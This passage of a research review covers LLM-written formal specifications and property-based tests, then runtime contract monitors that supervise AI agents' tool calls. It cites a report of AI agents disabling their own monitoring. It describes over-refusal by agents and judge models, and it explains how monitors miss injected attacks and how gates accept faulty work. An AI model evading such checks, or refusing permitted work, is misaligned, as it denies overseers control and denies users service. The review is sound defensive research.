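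The experiment used three models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning mode switched off. Each model received a requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a notation for C that resembles JML. The tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program satisfied the specification.

A good specification should make the proof fail if the program is faulty, but a proof can also fail because the specification is wrong or too complicated. The researchers therefore ran each specification as runtime checks on up to 40 test cases to see which results it accepted.

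| Specification for a faulty program | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the requirement | 235 (26%) | 222 (25%) | 219 (24%) |
| Proof failed, but the specification was wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Proof succeeded, specification misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Proof succeeded, specification partial | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Proof failed, unclear why | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not valid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |

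The figures in the top row are approximate. A specification had to reject only a little over 40% of the wrong results to count as a match, even if it also rejected right ones. But when people checked 150 of the specifications, they counted 41 matches, while the automatic method counted 29. The automatic method couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's specifications because they were too elaborate, so the model's true share may be well above 26%.

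With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C accepted only 33 of the 903 faulty programs (less than 4%), and 27 of those 33 specifications (81.82%) were misled. But with the same instructions, Frama-C could prove only 126 of the 500 correct programs, so about one in five of the 159 programs that passed was faulty. For the other two models, about half were. These shares depend on the proportion of faulty programs tested. With equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, GPT-5.5's share would be about one in eight.

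Correct programs are easier to prove when the specification copies the code. Across the three models, Frama-C proved 23% of the correct programs when the model saw only the code, 18% when it also saw the requirement, and 9% when it saw the requirement and just the function's name, inputs and output type. One problem asked for the number of cells in a diamond that grows in steps. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the code's formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the requirement, it described the growth step by step, and Frama-C couldn't show that this led to the same formula. Judging specifications by how many proofs succeed therefore favours models that copy.

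Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the copying with a system called RULER, in which the model works out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement before it sees the code. By itself, this raised the number of matching specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709, across all three models. With up to three rounds of repair, the number rose to 799 (29%), though during repair a model acting as judge could accept a specification even when the proof had failed. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with repair than without it. Its results peaked after one round and then declined, perhaps because further repair moved some specifications towards the faulty code.

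HoarePrompt, which uses no formal specifications, judged the programs much better. A model describes in plain language what is true at each point in a program, then decides whether the program meets the requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. The average of its success rates on the two groups was 91%, compared with 50% for guessing.

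On the same measure, the paper gives GPT-5.5's specifications 26%. This is too harsh, because it counts a faulty program as caught only if the specification matched the requirement. If every failed proof counts as a rejection, the figure for the full set of programs is about 61%, still far behind HoarePrompt. But HoarePrompt's answer is only a model's opinion, and it doesn't produce a contract that can be used to check the next version of the program.

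Models with reasoning switched on would probably do better, and so would the stronger models released since. But capability alone may not solve the problem. GPT-5.5 wrote valid ACSL for 81% of the faulty programs and GPT-5.4-mini for 54%, yet the two models had almost the same share of confirmed matches.

### Low scores in Rocq and TLA+

Two other studies from 2026 report low scores that partly reflect difficulties other than writing specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models specify 164 Python problems in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each specification had to accept hundreds of correct results and reject ten wrong ones from mutated programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 28%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest, at 1%.

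However, a specification counted as accepting a result only if a model could prove in Rocq that it did, and these proofs often failed. Yang and colleagues had also written all 164 specifications by hand, which took several person-weeks, but the best model could prove that only 50 of them accepted every correct result. Gemini's own specifications passed the full set of checks for 46 problems, so they did almost as well as the experts' on this measure.

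*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a language that engineers at Amazon and Microsoft have used to check the designs of large distributed systems. The main experiment used 25 open-weight models, 26 specifications and four prompt styles. At best, 26.6% of the attempts had valid syntax and 8.6% passed a model checker. All the passes came from the style that led the model through a specification part by part.

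The other three styles scored zero, partly because of missing modules and clashes between files. The researchers tried proprietary models such as GPT-5 with only one of those three styles. Many of the open-weight models were also small, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. TLA+ may still be harder for models than C or Java, because there are only hundreds of public examples.

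### Property-based tests for real programs

A property-based test can find a bug by checking a single property that a program should have, so the model doesn't need to write a complete specification. Maaz and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages. The agent used each module's code and documentation to choose properties the module should have, then tested them with Hypothesis. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the test was wrong before reporting a bug.

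The agent produced 984 reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs, including 16 (32%) that they would report to the developers. They estimated the cost at $9.93 per valid bug and called this an upper bound, because developers who know a package could direct the agent better. But their sample left out the fifth of the reports that a model had scored lowest. If none of those were valid, each valid bug would cost about $12. Each bug worth reporting would cost at least $17.

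Ranking the reports helped. Of the 21 that a model gave the highest score, 18 were valid. Human review still cost far more than computing. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a later phase in which they paid three experts to check the most serious reports. The experts spent an average of one hour on each bug.

In one successful case, the agent tested a NumPy function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values. The function occasionally returned negative numbers because of rounding errors, and NumPy's developers accepted a fix. In another case, the agent tested the obvious-sounding property that a function for calculating Easter always returns a Sunday, and reported that it sometimes didn't. The developers, who alone knew what the function was for, replied that this was intended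 because it supports more than one calendar.

The agent also wrote a test that couldn't fail, because it had wrapped the whole test in code that caught every error. It found this problem when it reviewed the test. After it removed the wrapper, the test exposed a bug.

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including PostgreSQL, PyTorch and the compilers GCC and Clang. In one experiment, writing tests for 300 features cost $671, or about $2.20 per feature. Most failures of the finished tests were false alarms. The researchers examined 30 failures at random and found that 9 were real, but with such a small sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

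A model sorted the failures to find bugs worth reporting, and the researchers read and reproduced each candidate before sending developers a total of 180 reports. Developers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and 68 are pending. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Of the 180 reports, 156 concerned wrong results rather than crashes, hangs or uncaught errors, so a test that checked no property would have missed them.

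These tests are less prone to misled properties, because the documentation states 78% of the properties and only 14% come from the code. For example, the manual for the job scheduler cronie explains how to write "every second day of the week, starting on Sunday". The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules, compared its results with cronie's list of times, and found that cronie had wrongly included midnight on a Monday.

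*PBT-Bench* (2026) plants bugs in 40 Python libraries to measure how many of them agents miss, which counting confirmed bugs can't show. The best agent found 83% of them. Different models missed different bugs, and the pooled tests from every combination of model and prompt reliably found 99.5%.

Partial contracts are a risk here too, even in the instructions people write for the agents. Maaz and colleagues gave the agent examples of good properties, including that a sorted list should contain the same set of elements as the original. A set ignores repetition, so a function that dropped duplicates would still satisfy this property. The sorting contract closed this gap by counting how many times each element appears.

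### Ways to check a specification

A compiler can confirm that a specification is well formed, but *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a well-formed specification may not match what the user wanted. A better check is to run the specification on a correct program and deliberately broken ones, as Endres and colleagues did. If it rejects a correct result, it is wrong or too strict, and if it accepts the broken programs, it is incomplete.

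This works well for research but is awkward in practice, because a team that already had a correct program would have less need for the specification. A few correct answers can partly replace the correct program. In the library example, one expected result, 0 for a book returned three days early, is enough to expose the faulty postcondition, which requires −3.

Another method is to derive the specification a second time, from the requirement alone, and look for disagreements. The second derivation must be independent of the first, or both may contain the same mistake. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a review of 300 problems, each with a postcondition in logical form, a runnable version, and often a proof that the two agree. Human review and proof together found errors in 22 problems. Human review alone caught nine specification errors where the proof had succeeded because the runnable version contained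 the same mistake.

A model can also write specifications from tests without seeing the code. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* describes a system that did this for JML, and its specifications passed a bounded check for 11 of 22 tasks. A model working this way can't copy the source code, but it can only learn about behaviour that the tests cover.

Checking each alarm may be enough for finding bugs. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that reasons about what each function should do, then writes a test for the whole program to confirm each suspected bug. The system found 522 new bugs in large programs that were written by AI agents and had already been tested and reviewed by their developers. If a wrong specification raises a false alarm, the test should fail to reproduce the supposed bug. But these tests can't expose a wrong specification that accepts buggy code,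 because it raises no alarm to check.

### Is a contract easier to read than code?

People could read the specification and leave the code to the computer. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes a trial of this approach on a simulated online banking system, in which the author reviewed the specifications and the program's output but never read the code line by line. The output looked right the first time, but once the specifications grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped tasks or whole sections without reporting it.

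No study seems to have compared people who judge a program by its contract with people who judge it by its code, but the evidence on reading contracts is discouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with postconditions written by models. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and they were equally confident about both kinds.

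The hardest case was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Only 10% of the programmers who saw its incorrect postcondition noticed the problem. The postcondition kept repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required the answer [1, 1] instead of [1]. Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall, and incomplete ones made people more confident. Programming experience made no detectable difference.

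Every incorrect postcondition in this experiment rejected at least one right answer, so a computer could have exposed it by running the correct function on suitable inputs. Testing can therefore catch many of the errors that readers miss. The experiment didn't test whether people can spot a postcondition that is wrong because the code is wrong.

Rules about sequences of events are no easier to check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would guarantee that a robot team won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept rules that could let the robots lose. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did better but were often overconfident.

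Concrete examples may be easier to judge than general rules. In the user study from *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), 15 developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often when the system gave them tests to approve or reject. The same approach could help people choose between contracts. Endres and colleagues describe a programmer who asks for a function to remove duplicates from a list. GPT-4 wrote one postcondition that allows the function to keep one copy of each repeated number, and another that requires it to remove every copy. A tool could ask the programmer whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], instead of asking them to read both postconditions.

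## How have contracts worked on AI agents?

In benchmark tests, monitors have stopped most of the tool calls that an agent's written rules forbid, usually without adding much delay or causing many tasks to fail. Researchers often judged the agents by the same rules that the monitors enforced, so these tests are better evidence that the monitors enforce their rules than that the rules were right.

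### From a tool call to a verdict

An AI agent acts on the outside world through tool calls, such as a request to look up an order or pay a refund. Each call has a name and arguments, so a monitor can treat it as an event, as PyMOP treats the opening of a file. Suppose a shop forbids refunds until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. The monitor starts as "unconfirmed", and a successful identity check moves it to "confirmed". A refund call in the "unconfirmed" state is a violation.

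A monitor for an AI agent can check each tool call before the tool runs, whereas a monitor for an ordinary program usually reports a violation after it happens. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes one such monitor for agents, ContrAgent. One of its example rules requires approval before any refund and limits the amount to $42. If the agent has approval but tries to refund $50, ContrAgent rejects the call. Depending on the contract, it can instead redirect the call to a safer one or pass the decision to a person. It also sends the agent the reason and, where possible, the required next step, so the agent can try again.

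Each ContrAgent contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, the assumption may be that a company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent stays within the authorised amount. These correspond roughly to a precondition and a postcondition. If the policy service supplies faulty data, the agent isn't to blame.

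### Cancelling a reservation

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, add a plan. Before the agent calls any tool, a model writes out the steps it might take, and a program verifier tries to prove that every path through them obeys the rules. A monitor still checks each call, because the proof may be incomplete and the agent may depart from the plan. Here is how one request proceeds, combining two versions of the researchers' example:

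1. A customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123.
2. The agent looks up the reservation. No rule restricts this call, so the monitor allows it and records the result.
3. The agent tries to cancel. One rule requires an earlier check, on the same reservation, that the customer hasn't yet taken any of the flights. The monitor finds no such check in its record, so it blocks the cancellation and tells the agent to make the check first.
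4. The agent makes the check, which confirms that all the flights are unused.
5. The agent calculates that the customer booked 12 hours ago. Another rule allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking.
6. The agent tries to cancel again. Both rules now hold, so the monitor lets the call through.
7. The monitor checks the cancellation tool's postcondition, that the reservation's status is now "cancelled". If this were false, the run would stop, because the proof relied on a wrong description of the tool.
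8. When the task ends, the monitor checks for any required step that the agent never took.

In design-by-contract terms, the agent is mostly the caller, and the tool is the routine. Of SOTERIA's 98 rules, 96 restrict when or how the agent may make a call. The other two require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. A monitor with these rules can stop an improper cancellation, but it can't check whether the customer meant a different reservation.

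### Results on benchmarks

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether the agent has obeyed its contract. Software called AgentAssert enforces these contracts. The table compares results with and without each system.

| | ContrAgent, live tasks | ContrAgent, recorded attacks | SOTERIA | AgentAssert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 280 customer-service tasks (SOPBench) | Runs by GPT-4o (AgentDojo) | 207 tasks, each with four models | 10 financial-advice tasks, each with seven models |
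| Rules | 38–65 checked per call | 8–14 checked per call | 98 | 12 |
| Who wrote them | A model, with human review | A model, with human review | A model, with human corrections | The system's developer |
| Rule-breaking | Forbidden tasks handled safely: 32% → 98% | Successful attacks: 48% → 11% | Violations: 305 → 0 | Strict rules obeyed: 96.1% → 97.3% |
| Tasks completed | 91% → 90% | 72.6% → 71.8% | Up in 9 of 12 comparisons, down in 2 | Not measured |
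| Overhead | 0.135 seconds per task | 0.16 milliseconds per call | 1.7–6.7 times the cost in customer service, cheaper elsewhere | Under 10 milliseconds per action, apparently without the judge |

The live ContrAgent test is the most encouraging. It used SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of service, including banks and hotels. Some tasks ask for things that the written procedure allows, and others for things it forbids. Putting the procedure in the agent's instructions also raised safety, to 94%, but the agent refused too much and completed only 64% of the permitted tasks. When a second language model judged every call, safety reached 98% but completion fell to 24%. When Xiao and colleagues used a weaker model as the agent, the written procedure achieved only 45% safety, while ContrAgent still achieved 98% because its verdicts don't depend on how well the agent reads the procedure.

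However, SOPBench suits monitors unusually well because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions, which the researchers compiled into rules. A company with a vague policy document would find such rules harder to write. The same rules also did worse on recordings of 23 models, catching about 75% of the unsafe runs overall and only 55% for the model used in the live test. The researchers attribute the misses to gaps in the rules.

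AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails and search results. In this test ContrAgent checked recordings, so the results don't show what the agent would have done after a block. ContrAgent monitors only tool calls, and 82% of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call.

SOTERIA's zero violations were close to guaranteed, because its monitor blocks calls that break the rules and He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules. They also corrected or added some of those rules while auditing the results. An agent can satisfy the rules and still break the policy behind them. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formula is a partial contract, like a sorting contract that checks only the order. It accepts either amount in either case, so an agent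 could pay $100 for a delay without causing a violation.

SOTERIA had a mixed effect on how many tasks the agent completed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44 of the 50 airline tasks with SOTERIA and 32 without any monitor, and 26 of those 32 were free of violations. The plan probably helped, since unguided agents often gathered all the information they needed and then handed the customer to a human. But on 43 longer tasks involving files, documents and terminal commands, the model completed 8 with SOTERIA and 13 without a monitor. Only 5 of those 13 were free of violations, so which result is better depends on how much the rules matter. Some are mild, such as requiring the agent to list a folder before writing a file in it.

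The gains in completed tasks are also uncertain, because the main experiment ran each task only once. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts at planning, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a simpler rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%. That difference is too small to show which is better.

In the airline test, planning reduced violations for one model but not for another, and adding the monitor brought both to zero. GPT-5.4-mini had 29 violations with neither a plan nor a monitor. Unverified plans cut this to 13, and verified plans cut it to 10 or 12, depending on how the model built them. Gemini 3 Flash had 25 violations with neither, and between 22 and 27 with plans alone.

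### More violations with a contract than without

Bhardwaj's main experiment used a contract for a financial adviser. The contract had strict rules, such as never revealing personal data, and soft ones, such as keeping a professional tone. Agents broke the soft rules an average of 6.15 times per session with the contract and 0.10 times without it.

I find it hard to accept Bhardwaj's argument that the contract only made the agents' violations visible and didn't make the agents worse. The experiment also ran the evaluator on transcripts of the sessions without a contract, and it found almost no such violations. Either the contract made the agents behave worse, or the evaluation treated the two groups of sessions differently. The contract didn't prevent soft violations in either case. The improvement on strict rules was statistically significant for only two of the seven models, partly because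 the others already obeyed them almost perfectly.

The paper also models how behaviour drifts during a long conversation. If behaviour drifts at rate α and corrections pull it back at a faster rate γ, the expected drift should settle at α/γ. In 12-turn conversations, drift was stable at first but rose in the second half. For GPT-5.2 it rose from about 0.083 to 0.169. It stayed below the alarm threshold, but showing that it settles would take a longer test.

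He and colleagues included Bhardwaj's method in their comparison. Across all their tests, it reduced violations from 305 to 223, or by about 27%. Because they were testing a competitor's system, they may not have set it up as well as its developer would have.

### False alarms and the work of writing rules

The clearest figure on false alarms comes from a test in which ContrAgent checked 571 recorded agent runs for unsafe behaviour. About 3% of its alarms were false, compared with 83% for the handwritten Java rules. But 301 of the 571 runs were unsafe, a far higher share than a company would hope to see in practice. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe runs and raised an alarm on roughly 3% of the safe ones. If those rates held but only 1% of runs were unsafe, about 77% of its alarms would be false.

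On the recorded SOPBench runs, Xiao and colleagues found that ContrAgent wrongly blocked less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models. The highest rate was 4.5%. These rates are good for customer service, but a company handling a million requests a month could still have thousands wrongly blocked.

He and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for SOTERIA, but at least one of its published rules would raise false alarms. The rule forbids any terminal command that contains both the letters "rm", the Unix command for deleting files, and a file extension such as ".csv". It would forbid `cat form.csv`, which only displays a file, because "form" contains "rm".

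Other alarms are correct but trivial. ContrAgent also checked recorded customer-service runs against 37 rules. Depending on the type of service, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks on all four attempts, but it never did so without breaking a rule on at least one attempt. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed on all four attempts with no violation rises from 0% to between 19% and 59%.

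A contract's wording can also trigger a separate safety filter. When Bhardwaj put the financial contract into the agents' instructions, words such as "prohibited" caused the cloud provider's filter to block 40–60% of legitimate sessions. The main experiments used a less restrictive filter and softer wording.

For each of their three benchmarks, He and colleagues spent a few hours on the rules, mostly reading the policies and checking a model's drafts. Writing strong contracts for EiffelBase took about five weeks. This comparison overstates the advantage of the agent rules, which are much simpler and mostly restate existing written policies. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much work ContrAgent's rules took.

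### When the supplier is a model

Unlike a routine, which normally behaves the same way until somebody changes the program, an agent can behave differently without any edit to the company's own code. According to *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), this can happen when the provider retires a model version, a manager revises a policy, or another system changes its data format. Song therefore treats the contract as the stable part of the system and retests the agent against it after each such change.

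The same request can also produce different results each time. Song's contracts describe a set of acceptable outcomes rather than one correct output, and these can include referring the case to a person. Testers run each scenario several times, and the agent passes only if it succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds in 95% of independent trials would pass a four-trial test only 81% of the time. But even a perfect record is weak evidence against rare failures, because an agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without breaking it.

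Bhardwaj builds the uncertainty into the contract, which must hold with at least a stated probability *p*. Departures from the soft rules must stay within a tolerance *δ*, and the agent must recover from them within *k* steps. This may be reasonable for rules about tone, but a company is unlikely to accept a 97% chance that an agent keeps personal data private. It makes more sense to enforce strict rules outside the model, as ContrAgent and SOTERIA do. The agent may still behave unpredictably, but a forbidden call won't reach the tool if the rule covers it.

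Song's contracts also cover the mistake of treating missing information as a negative answer, which ordinary contracts seldom mention. If a database of available places times out, an agent may conclude that no places are available. The contract requires the agent to report the failed lookup and either make no decision or pass the case to a person. Song illustrates the method with two worked examples but acknowledges that neither is a controlled experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the method makes agents more reliable.

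*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that older methods of specifying software don't transfer directly to agents, because agents follow prompts and their behaviour is partly random. This fairly describes what an agent writes to a customer, but it fits tool calls less well, because their names and arguments have a fixed form. ContrAgent could therefore use established monitoring techniques with few changes.

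### Who decides that the work is finished?

In many agent systems, a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished, so the agent in effect judges its own postcondition. Agents have sometimes treated checks as obstacles, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes separating the worker that attempts a task from a "gate" that decides whether the result is acceptable. The worker cannot modify the gate, and a fixed budget limits the number of attempts. The paper proves that the system never marks a step as done without a verdict from the gate, whatever the worker reports.

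The proof doesn't show that the verdict is right. When the researchers tested a catalogue of their own gates, they found 47 faulty ones in code that had already passed review and shipped. These gates could accept work because the thing they were meant to check was missing, much as an empty list passes a check that it is sorted. One gate meant to catch invented legal citations built its search pattern from its list of known sources, so it never examined an invented citation to a source outside that list.

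The researchers repaired the gates and tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the gates accepted none. When the researchers damaged results in new ways, the same gates accepted 23.3% of them. The gates had scored perfectly on the first test because it used the kinds of damage that had guided the repairs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also consider adding a language model as a second judge. If both the gate and the model must approve a result, the model can't make the system accept anything the gate would have rejected. It can only reject more work, some of it good. The system could reject a lot of good work this way, given how many permitted tasks failed when a second model judged every call in SOPBench.

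The researchers acknowledge that separating the gate from the worker doesn't make their mistakes independent. If similar models produce the gate and the work, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Language models can copy a program's bug into its specification, and preventing the worker from modifying the gate doesn't stop this.

### Duties with no formal statement

Many of an agent's duties are hard to express as rules about tool calls. "Be helpful" is an extreme case, but even fact-checking, which has an established routine and a code of conduct, can be hard to specify. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods that apply, or might apply, to fact-checking. None formally specified how to turn a public statement into a checkable claim or how to correct a published verdict. Software already matches new claims with earlier ones and writes justifications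 for verdicts, but the review found no stated criterion for doing either correctly.

Developers can leave such duties out of the contract or ask a model to judge them. ContrAgent's developers left them out and noted that harmful text needs a separate check. Bhardwaj used a model to judge the soft rules, so the contract can cover tone and the quality of advice. But the verdict is then an opinion, and it takes longer. A language model typically needs seconds to respond, so the reported overhead of under 10 milliseconds can't include the model's judgment.

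### Rules that no finite run can settle

Some rules are precise but can't be decided while the agent is running. Researchers call a rule monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, the run could still continue in a way that shows whether the agent kept or broke the rule. "Never pay a refund before approval" is monitorable because one unapproved refund breaks it, and so is "Send a report at some point", because sending the report satisfies it.

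The rule "every refund eventually gets a confirmation" is not monitorable, for the same reason as the earlier rule about eventually closing every file. A missing confirmation might still arrive, and an agent that has confirmed every refund so far might pay another and never confirm it.

ContrAgent checks such rules when the session ends. It reminds the agent of any unfinished duties and counts those still undone as violations. Alternatively, the rule can require the confirmation to be the agent's next action. SOTERIA's verifier tries to prove in advance that every path through the plan includes the required follow-up. An agent that runs indefinitely has no end of session, so its rules need deadlines.

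Even with a deadline, a missing action is harder to handle than a forbidden one. The monitor can stop an improper refund, but if the agent never sends a confirmation, the monitor can only remind it, block its other calls or alert a person.

### The case for optimism

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that runtime verification and language models can make up for each other's weaknesses. A monitor can supervise a model using only the model's observable behaviour. Models can translate plain-language requirements into formal rules, and they can also predict likely next events, which would let monitors warn of violations earlier. Ferrando presents this as a vision and reports no experiments, but later results allow a partial test.

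The argument about supervision has held up best. ContrAgent's safety score didn't change when a weaker model replaced the agent, and SOTERIA's monitor enforced its rules on four models. So far, though, "observable behaviour" has mostly meant tool calls. For example, a monitor can detect that an agent paid a $40 refund but can't determine whether the customer deserved it.

The evidence that models can write the rules is weaker. Models sped up the work for He and colleagues, who still had to correct mistakes and add missing rules, some only after seeing the results. Ferrando anticipated this problem and warned against accepting rules from a model without formal validation. But, as with contracts for code, a rule can pass validation and still not be what somebody wanted.

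ContrAgent and SOTERIA don't test the proposal about prediction. SOTERIA looks ahead by trying to prove things about a plan, rather than by predicting what the agent will do. Ferrando argues that prediction is safe to add because a monitor can ignore unreliable predictions and return to ordinary checking. That works only if the monitor can detect which predictions are unreliable. A wrong prediction made with high confidence could still stop a safe action, and if people came to rely on early warnings, a missed warning could also do harm.

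Speed is also a problem, as Ferrando recognises, because a car may not have time to wait for a language model. Ordinary monitoring is much faster. With 43 contracts, ContrAgent finished 99% of its checks in under 1.4 milliseconds.
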